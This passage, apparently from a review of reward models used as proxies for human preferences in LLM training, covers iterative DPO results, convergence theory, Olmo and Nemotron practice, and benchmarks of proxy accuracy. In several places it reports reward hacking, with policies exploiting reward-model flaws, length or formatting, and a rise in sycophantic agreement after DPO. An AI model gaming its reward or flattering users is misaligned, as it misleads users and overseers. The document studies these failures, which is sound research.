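Dong and colleagues evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, both of which use GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model and corrects for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the version they used does not correct for length. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, needs no judge because the answers are known.

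| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Three rounds with the proxy | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| The same, with UltraRM-13B as the proxy | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

These were strong results for 2024. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through a much more expensive process, scored 22.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 20.6 on Arena-Hard. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the three rounds added 6.5 points on GSM8K and 7 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on four other academic tests changed by less than three points, so the policy got better at conversation without a general loss of ability.

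The gap between 22.5 and 31.3 may not be due only to labelling fresh responses, because the prompts, the labels and the amount of training also differed. The fixed dataset was Nectar, which belongs to neither mixture, and the team made one pass through it instead of two. The Meta experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues is better evidence that fresh responses help, because it varied only how often the policy wrote new ones.

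Fresh responses did not reliably help when a weaker proxy labelled them. With UltraRM-13B, the reward model that Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback, the policy scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO on the fixed dataset, although it did slightly better on Arena-Hard. The policy's responses were also the longest, and UltraRM-13B's scores had an average correlation with length of 0.19, against 0.06 for the team's own reward model. Dong and colleagues add that UltraRM-13B may reward code with many comments, which look helpful but are of no use to people. A developer who swaps one open proxy for another can therefore lose the benefit of the method.

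The length penalty subtracted 0.001 points for each character, so a response 1,000 characters longer than another lost one more point than it did. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is enough to cut an even chance of winning to 27%. Average response length fell by 42%. The shorter answers scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard, and Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers. Their experiment can't show which version people would prefer, because both benchmarks used a language model as the judge.

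They were cautious about the benchmarks. The same policy scored 37.2 instead of 31.3 on AlpacaEval 2 under a different configuration of the judge, which they say agrees better with people. They could also have raised the score to 44.8, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose the published version after people had looked at its responses to randomly chosen prompts, so people still helped decide how far to optimize against the proxy.

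### Where the gain comes from

The reward model does not change during the three rounds. Everything in its labels comes from the old comparisons and the weights it started with, so the rounds add no information about what people want. They can, however, make better use of the existing information.

Dong and colleagues conjecture that this works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that generates them. Similarly, someone who has read many explanations can often pick the clearer of two new ones without being able to write it. A reward model may learn from labelled pairs what a good answer looks like and recognise it in unlabelled responses. The policy then learns from those judgements to produce such answers more often. The method resembles semi-supervised learning, long used in machine learning, in which a model trained on a few labelled examples labels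 a larger set for further training.

Hoang Tran and colleagues at Snorkel AI had earlier used PairRM, a pairwise preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to label the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model over several rounds. Dong and colleagues report that the resulting model scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.1% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model. PairRM is far too small to write answers of that quality. This supports at least part of the conjecture, since PairRM evidently did not need to write better than the policy to improve it.

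A direct test would compare a policy trained with DPO on MIX2 to one trained using a reward model built from MIX2. Both would use the same labels, so any difference would come from how the training used them. Dong and colleagues did not run this comparison. Google DeepMind found that offline training makes policies better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones, which fits the conjecture but does not prove it.

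Sampling both responses from the current policy is itself useful, because a fixed dataset may contain errors that the policy no longer makes and miss ones that it does. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also makes the labels more reliable if the proxy's mistakes are random, because a mistake is less likely to reverse a large difference than a small one. But if the proxy consistently favours long responses, the top response will tend to be long and the bottom one short, so this selection can amplify the bias. The method therefore depends on premise 3, that the proxy's errors are small and unsystematic.

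Part of the gain may come from sources other than people's recorded preferences. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels in MIX2 and also judged the benchmarks, so a policy that learned from the proxy to write answers GPT-4 rates highly would score higher even if people were indifferent to the change. The proxy also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training at Meta, and some of what it learned from Meta's data may have carried over. The policy started without that training. The prompts may have helped too, because five of their six sources also supplied pairs to MIX2, and the proxy may have judged answers to prompts it had seen in training.

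Some of the improvement was in presentation. When asked what gremolata is, the policy trained on a fixed dataset correctly described it in one paragraph as a garnish of parsley, garlic and lemon zest. The policy trained over the three rounds gave the same facts as a numbered list, with proportions and instructions for making it. Dong and colleagues count clearer structure and more detail among the main reasons for the higher win rate. Many readers would prefer the second answer, but a policy can learn to format its answers well from a proxy that captures little else about what people want.

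### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Dong and colleagues also cite a 2023 theorem by Xiong and colleagues that repeated rounds of this kind converge on the best policy. The theorem concerns the KL-penalised objective introduced earlier, with the true reward r* instead of a learned one. J(π) denotes the value of that objective under policy π.

For any error ε, after roughly d rounds of roughly d/ε² comparisons each, a learner will, with high probability, have found a policy whose value of J is within ε of the best possible. Here d measures how complicated the preferences are. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, d is the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons in each round.

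The proof assumes that every comparison comes from a preference oracle, an idealised judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r*. In each round of the theoretical procedure, one policy performs as well as it can given the data so far, while a second explores responses about which the data provide little information. The oracle's answers then improve the estimate of r*, so exploration helps by giving the learner information it did not have.

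In the practical version, the labels come from the reward model r̂, which the developer trained before the first round and could inspect at any time. New labels can help the policy learn which responses r̂ scores highly, but not where r̂ differs from r*. If the theorem's other conditions hold, its guarantee applies with r̂ in place of r*, and the policy approaches the best policy as measured by r̂.

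A short calculation shows what this leaves out. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, and let π̂ be a policy within ε of the best under the proxy. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + [average of r* − r̂ over responses from π*] + [average of r̂ − r* over responses from π̂]

More rounds of training can shrink ε, but they don't necessarily shrink the other two terms. The second term is large if the proxy underrates the responses of the best policy, π*, and the third is large if it overrates those of the policy in training. The third can grow during training, because training moves the policy towards responses the proxy overrates. If the proxy overrates the finished policy's responses by half a point on average and rates those of π* correctly, the finished policy may fall half a point short of π* however long the training lasts.

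Ye and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the recipe, make the same point about their own theory. They drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and look for a policy that the oracle prefers, after KL penalties, to any competitor. Their online method still needs access to that oracle. They warn that with only a fixed dataset, strong optimisation against a fitted preference model can lower performance under the true one, because optimisation pushes the policy towards pairs that the fitted model estimates badly.

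Their remedy for the fixed-dataset case is pessimism. The learner keeps every preference model that is reasonably consistent with the data and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons but grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the dataset covers the best policy's responses. That coefficient is probably enormous for language models. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two chat models from the same Gemma family, so data from one is little help in judging many of the responses the other would write. Dong and colleagues used the scores of a single fitted reward model without adjusting them for uncertainty, and relied mainly on the KL penalty as a restraint. The evidence for their method is therefore experimental, and the theorem does not guarantee that another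 proxy would do as well.

### How open-model developers use proxies now

By late 2025, leading developers of open models had stopped relying on one preference model to judge everything. When a program could check an answer, they used the result of that check as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used learned preference models and prompted judges for the rest, mainly open-ended conversation.

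*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of fully open models, describes a reasoning model trained without any proxy of the kind Dong and colleagues built. For DPO, the team took the preferred response to each prompt from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody compared the two responses, because the method, delta learning, assumes that the stronger model's answer is usually better. Further supervised training on Qwen3 32B's answers made the reasoning model worse, but training on the contrast between those answers and the weaker model's improved it. The team took about a sixth of its 200,000 prompts from UltraFeedback but did not use that dataset's GPT-4 ratings.

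The team then ran reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code against tests, and checked whether responses followed formatting instructions. A fifth of the prompts were general chat, and for these the team prompted Qwen3 32B to score each response between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The team dropped the KL penalty and saw no overoptimisation, perhaps because programs that check answers are harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model.

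| Stage of the 32B reasoning model | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1 | 78.1 |

In the larger model, mathematics kept improving, but the chat score peaked after DPO and then fell back to where it had started, even with a prompted judge on a fifth of the prompts. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on AlpacaEval 2 instead rose from 50.6 after DPO to 52.1 after reinforcement learning, both far above the 31.3 that an 8-billion-parameter policy had reached in 2024.

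Replacing judgements with an assumption about model strength can make a model more likely to agree with users in order to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose DPO data combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The rate was lower when the team trained only on the GPT-judged pairs than when it trained only on the delta-learning pairs.

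Nvidia's Nemotron models stay closer to the 2024 recipe. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a proxy on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and the part of a 140,000-conversation Arena dataset that is licensed for commercial use. The proxy is a generative reward model trained from Qwen3-235B, which is many times larger than the policy. It writes an analysis of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6.

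Such a judge takes a lot of compute to run, and the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which took 16. Each response came first in one of its comparisons and second in the other, which reduced the effect of position. The reward was the average of a response's scores from its two comparisons, with an adjustment in favour of shorter responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same preference data but compared every pair.

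Later versions gave the proxy a larger part in training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it supplied rewards throughout a stage that also trained the policy in 21 environments for mathematics, code, safety, tool use and other tasks, and again in a final stage devoted to the proxy's rewards. Nvidia also trained the proxy to follow written principles, so that developers could steer the policy on safety or on how it describes itself. Some instruction-following tasks used a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance. A policy can also learn to raise its reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all tasks at once is less prone to this than training on them one after another.

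Mixing the rewards did not fix the proxy's weakness. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than they were. Generative reward models helped, but substantial failures remained. PairRM, a tiny judge, had improved a much larger policy for a few rounds. Nvidia's experience suggests that the advantage of judging over writing does not last when a stronger policy is trained for longer.

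Nvidia responded by building a new proxy from the Ultra model itself and training it on more data. It also divided the preference training into several rounds. After each round, the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then assembled data to correct them. The proxy still supplied the labels, but developers now adjusted what it rewarded between rounds, which they could do without retraining it because it follows written principles.

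In the main stage of reinforcement learning described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), software sends each response either to a program that can check it or to a reward model. Nvidia then trains separate specialist models, including one for conversation that learns mainly from a new version of the Ultra proxy. The proxy compares each of the specialist's responses with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the average of the proxy's scores on the individual criteria. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each word. The conversation specialist handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this process and 30% in the second.

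Developers can also reuse a proxy to train models other than the one it was built for. Nvidia reused the Ultra reward model for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a vision-language model meant to run on local hardware. Reuse avoids collecting new labels and training a new proxy, but any flaw in the old proxy can affect every model trained with it.

The learned proxy is now used mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer, which are also the tasks where people's preferences matter most and are most likely to differ. For these tasks, Nvidia supplemented old open datasets with more recent human comparisons when training the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super*. It also trained the conversation specialist in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* on newly collected preference data.

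## How well proxies agree with people, and what agreement predicts

The second premise of the substitution argument is that a model trained on open datasets can predict people's judgements on pairs of responses it has never seen. Researchers usually test this by measuring accuracy, which is how often the model picks the response that a person picked. Whether an accuracy of 65% is poor depends on how often people agree with each other.

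### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another, and a test records the choice of one person picked at random. A proxy that picks the more popular response will match that choice 70% of the time. No proxy can do better, because the two responses don't show which person was picked. In general, if a share p of people prefer the first response, the best possible accuracy on that pair is max(p, 1 − p), and the best possible accuracy on a whole test is the average of this value over its pairs.

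If the test recorded the majority's choice instead, the same proxy would score 100%. When three students checked GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback, GPT-4 matched individual students 59.7% of the time and their majority 68.6%.

If a fraction p of people prefer the first of two responses, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.7, they agree 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. A proxy that always guesses the popular choice would match a random person's label 70% of the time, the highest rate possible for that pair. A proxy can therefore agree with a person more often than another person would.

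Agreement rates between annotators give a rough range for the highest rate at which a proxy could match an individual annotator's choices. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, about 84% would choose the majority's preference each time, and that would be the ceiling. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the ceiling would be about 73%. Any other pattern gives a ceiling between those figures.

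Researchers also rank many language models by a proxy's judgments of their responses, then compare that ranking with one based on people's votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the proxy and the voters put the models in the same order.

| Proxy | Agreement with single votes | Correlation with voters' ranking |
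|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| A baseline that favours longer responses | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model matched fewer votes than the length baseline but ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the voters did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 60.3% agreement for the model on the same benchmark, so the size of the gap may depend on how the test was run.

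The two measures differ because averaging removes some errors and keeps others. Suppose a proxy matches each vote with probability 0.57, whichever models wrote the responses. A language model that wins 60% of people's votes then wins about 51% of the proxy's (0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.40). Its lead is smaller, but with enough comparisons it still ranks above a model that wins half of people's votes. A proxy's preference for longer responses doesn't average out, because it helps the same wordy models every time.

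### What the benchmarks test

RewardBench, which Dong and colleagues used to test their proxy, is the oldest of the standard tests and has 2,985 pairs of responses from 23 sources. Some pairs contain correct code and buggy code, and others contain a refusal and a compliant answer to a request that a model should refuse. Its makers built the pairs partly automatically and then checked them by hand. Most people would probably agree on which response is better, so disagreement among people hardly limits how high a proxy can score. Frick and colleagues object that many of the worse responses contain artificial errors, unlike the mistakes a policy makes in training.

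Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Arena. The votes come from a sample of 50,000 conversations, balanced so that the 20 models appeared equally often and filtered to remove private and harmful material. A little over half of the prompts are in English. All 20 models had some form of preference training, which makes their responses harder to tell apart. PPE leaves out ties when calculating accuracy. A second part of PPE tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each.

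*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, a proxy must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A proxy that beat each wrong response 80% of the time, independently, would beat all three only 51% of the time.

The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The proxy should score every right answer above every wrong one. The score gap should also be wider between right and wrong answers than among the right ones, so that training doesn't push a policy towards always answering "red".

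For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues chose questions with right answers because they consider human preferences too subjective a target. For example, programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate. A high score therefore shows that a proxy can recognise responses that are good by the benchmark's criteria. PPE's votes are a more direct test of whether a proxy can predict what people choose.

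### Why high RewardBench scores stopped meaning much

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares many judges on seven benchmarks. The table shows a selection. J1-Llama-70B, like Nvidia's model, is a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 |
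| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3 | not reported | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Several language models, prompted and combined | 93.9 | 83.2 | 75.7 | 89.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 |

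The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored almost ten points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, but its agreement with human votes was only half a point higher. With about 16,000 votes, chance alone could produce a difference that small. The newer Qwen3-8B model scored slightly lower than the 27B model on RewardBench, 93.7 against 94.3, but it agreed with people on 70.6% of votes, compared with 63.6% for the 27B model.

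The Skywork team found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less correlated for other groups' reward models than for their own.

Each PPE pair has only one vote, so nobody can directly calculate the ceiling that disagreement among voters puts on scores. But an experimental version of the Llama-based Skywork model, trained on a larger dataset, reached 79.8%, so the ceiling can't be far below 80%. Voter disagreement therefore doesn't explain why earlier proxies stayed near 64%.

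How well a proxy predicts people also depends on which people supplied its training data. Of the reward models that the Skywork team trained on single open datasets, the one trained on 100,000 Arena votes agreed most often with PPE's votes, at 69.4%, but its average over all seven benchmarks was 61.7, near the bottom of the list. A model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF agreed with Arena voters 41.9% of the time, which is below chance. Arena voters dislike refusals, which the HH-RLHF labels favor. The curated Skywork data drew on public collections that included Arena votes, so some of the new models' advantage on PPE may come from training on votes from the same site.

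### Prompted judges and trained proxies

A developer without any preference data can use a prompted judge instead. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google with PaLM 2. They asked the model to explain which of two summaries was better, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They repeated this with the summaries swapped and averaged the results.

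With the best prompts, the largest PaLM 2 model matched people's labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. People agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the summary pairs. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the original annotator was confident, and people probably agree more often on those. The smallest PaLM 2 model did much worse, matching only 62.7% of the labels. In 56% of cases, it chose the same position again after the two summaries were swapped.

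By 2025, trained proxies and prompted judges had different strengths. GPT-4o predicted Arena votes better than the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM reward model, although GPT-4o scored more than eight points lower on RewardBench. The best prompted judge in the Skywork comparison combined the language models that had helped label the team's training data. It scored 75.7% on human votes, compared with 77.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 79.8% for that proxy's experimental version. On questions with checkable answers, the judge scored 89.6%, while the two proxies scored 83.4% and 87.2%.

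Scores on RewardBench 2 show a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, picked the right answer to 89.8% of the mathematics questions, compared with 77.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The Skywork model was far better at detecting when a response had drifted from the request, scoring 98.4% to Gemini's 80.5%. A large general model can work out answers that a small reward model cannot, while training on preference pairs seems to help more with other aspects of quality.

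Generative reward models try to combine the two approaches. J1-Llama-70B scored 8.5 points higher than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B on correctness but only 2.1 points higher on human votes. The two models differ in training data as well as method, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Reasoning would plausibly help more with checking a proof than with predicting which of two sound answers a person will prefer.

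In these comparisons, the best trained proxies led the judges by a few points at predicting human votes. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and general models have improved greatly since, so that lead may not hold against the models a developer could prompt today.

### Whether agreement predicts a better policy

Agreement with people on a fixed set of pairs is useful to a developer mainly if it predicts how good a policy trained with the proxy will be. Frick and colleagues tested this with human votes. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, they built a dataset that paired its highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, then trained a policy on that dataset with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and visitors cast 12,190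 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

| Reward model | Agreement with PPE votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
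| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |

The best proxy raised the score by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the starting model. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 1228, so DPO with the best proxy closed about three quarters of the gap between the two sizes. Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement in the votes, including by far the largest, which has 340 billion parameters.

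Agreement with single votes predicted the results better than any other measure of human preference that Frick and colleagues tried. The correlation between the proxies' rankings of models and people's rankings, on which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did so well, predicted almost nothing. One likely reason is that a policy learns from individual pairs, so errors that would cancel out in a ranking still affect its training. A proxy's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the results better than its average score did, which fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever the proxy judges badly. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but all nine models came from near the top of RewardBench, which left little range in which a positive relationship could appear.

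Their overall correlation with the Arena results was 0.77, but with only nine policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Most of the training prompts came from Arena, as did the votes used to evaluate both the proxies and the policies, so the result is weaker evidence about other groups of people. The experiment also used a single round of DPO on responses from the starting model, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a proxy than repeated training does.

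The Skywork team's own experiment supports this. The team trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with four of its reward models. For both starting models, the reward model that agreed more with PPE votes always produced the policy that scored higher on four chat benchmarks. The weakest of the four left the Llama policy at 31.6, slightly below the 33.2 from supervised fine-tuning alone, while the strongest raised it to 40.9.

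### Agreement matters less when the policy moves

Malik and colleagues compared two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n sampling, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from one fixed language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring one. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

PPO gave a different result when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting model and averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality. Their test averages were close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reaches with DPO. The starting model averaged 54.1.

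Some reward models with still higher scores gave the policy little or no improvement. They had been built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI had trained these two models differently from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when a reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

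This lineage rule has exceptions. The Skywork team's Llama-based reward model trained a Qwen policy to an average of 52.3 on chat benchmarks, above the 51.2 of Qwen's official chat model. Dong and colleagues also used a proxy and a policy with different histories. Their proxy came from Meta's chat model, and their policy came from the base model without Meta's chat training. The Skywork team took its prompts from the pool that supplied its preference data, so its reward models scored responses to familiar kinds of requests, which may have made up for the difference in lineage. The safest conclusion is that a proxy's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results when it trains a policy with a different history.

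Part of the difference between best-of-n and PPO may lie in what each takes from the proxy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which is also what accuracy measures. PPO uses their size as well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which for a prompt x and policy π is

Var = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² over responses y from π

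where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The variance is also half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. It is therefore low when the proxy gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, even if it puts those responses in the right order.

Low variance in the rewards a proxy gives a policy's responses provably slows policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time rises tenfold. This limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy's, so a policy can improve very slowly even under a proxy that ranks every pair correctly.

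A very inaccurate proxy can also train a policy quickly. For example, a proxy might rank the best of 100 possible responses first but reverse the order of the other 99. It would be right about only the 99 pairs that include the best response, out of 4,950, so its accuracy would be 2%. If it scores the best response much higher than the rest, training still moves the policy towards that response. Razin and colleagues proved that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly compared with some reward model of this low accuracy.

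The variance of a proxy's scores depends on the policy as well as the proxy. A proxy that separates terrible answers from passable ones, but gives all passable answers about the same score, will train a weak policy quickly and a strong one slowly. No benchmark that tests only the proxy can detect this difference.

The proof that accurate proxies can train a policy more slowly assumes a simplified policy, with a separate adjustable number for every response, and exact calculations where real training uses samples. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory, and in some of them a proxy with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did. The theory applies less directly to recipes like Dong and colleagues', because DPO learns which response scored highest and which scored lowest but not how far apart the scores were.

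### When more accurate judges train worse policies

Agreement can mislead even when training uses only the ranking of the responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied models that judge creative writing, which no program can mark as right or wrong. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes for pairs of stories from LitBench and used it as the "gold model", whose verdicts are treated as correct. It matched 79% of the votes on held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train two kinds of smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters: "answer-only" judges, trained by supervised learning to output a verdict immediately, and "thinking" judges, trained by reinforcement learning to reason first.

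On a fixed set of story pairs, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one. They compared the two kinds of judge in eight settings, matching judge size and policy size in each. In seven, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two thirds of comparisons. In five settings, the advantage was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

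The same thing happened during the training of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge matched the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that a judge that has learned the fixed pairs more closely may be less reliable on the new kinds of story a policy writes as it changes, but they could not reliably check the judges' individual verdicts during training. Judge size still helped, and with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge gave the best result.

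A learned 32B judge rated the trained policies, and no person checked its ratings. That judge was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the others, so it may have similar biases to the answer-only judges that did well by its ratings. When a different and larger Qwen3 model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the answer-only side in about half the cases (42 of 80). In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highly rated policy began with the same line, which readers might not have enjoyed. The reasoning and answer-only judges also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm.

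Lee and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap between accuracy and results, in a study that did include human judgments. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and one on labels from PaLM 2, tested both against held-out human labels, and used each to train a policy.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | People's verdict on the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
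| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Equal (50% preferred the AI-labelled one) |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Equal (52%) |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of responses harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels |

The reward models trained on human labels had an advantage in the accuracy test because the test labels came from the same annotation projects as their training labels. That advantage did not carry over to the policies. In another comparison on summaries, a reward model with 77.9% accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 74.2%, although two policies are too few to establish a pattern.

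Accuracy can therefore rule out a very poor proxy, but it is unreliable for choosing between reasonable ones. Training a policy with each proxy and having people compare the results is more reliable. Frick and colleagues needed more than 12,000 votes to do this for nine proxies, and developers who use a proxy because they lack annotators will rarely be able to collect that many.

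## Systematic errors in learned preference models

Premise 3 of the substitution argument is that the proxy's errors are small and unsystematic enough to train against. This premise can fail even when there are few errors, if they are all biased in the same direction.

Suppose a proxy compares pairs of equally good responses, one longer than the other. If its errors are random, it picks the longer response about half the time, and in 10,000 pairs the count will usually fall within 100 of 5,000. If a bias makes it pick the longer one 55% of the time, the count will be near 5,500. With 100 pairs, a biased proxy would be hard to tell from an unbiased one. As labels accumulate, random errors average out and the bias becomes clearer, so a policy trained on them learns to write longer responses.

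A proxy gives the same response the same score every time, so its error on that response is fixed. Errors cancel only across different responses, and only if they are unrelated to any feature the policy can change.

### Three origins of bias

A bias can enter a proxy in three ways. The people who labelled the data may have had it, as Arena's voters do when they mark down refusals. The reward model may introduce it while generalising. For example, if the better answers in a dataset are usually longer, the model may learn to reward length itself, even if the annotators cared only about content. Or the reward model may inherit the bias from the pretrained language model it was built on.

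A developer can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time.

| What to vary | What to hold fixed | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Base model, prompts and responses | A bias that changes with the labels comes from them |
| The base model | Labels and training settings | A bias that changes with the base model is inherited |
| One feature of a response, such as length | The rest of its content | A preference that the reward model shows and people don't is one it added or inherited |

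If reward models built from several base models and trained on the same labels all end up with a preference that people lack, it probably arose from how the models generalised. But base models trained on similar web text may share some biases, so it also helps to test them for the preference before training them on labels.

Ordinary reward models pass on biases in their labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) altered varying numbers of labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations. The more labels they altered, the more stereotyped the resulting policies became when standard reward models chose the policies' training responses.

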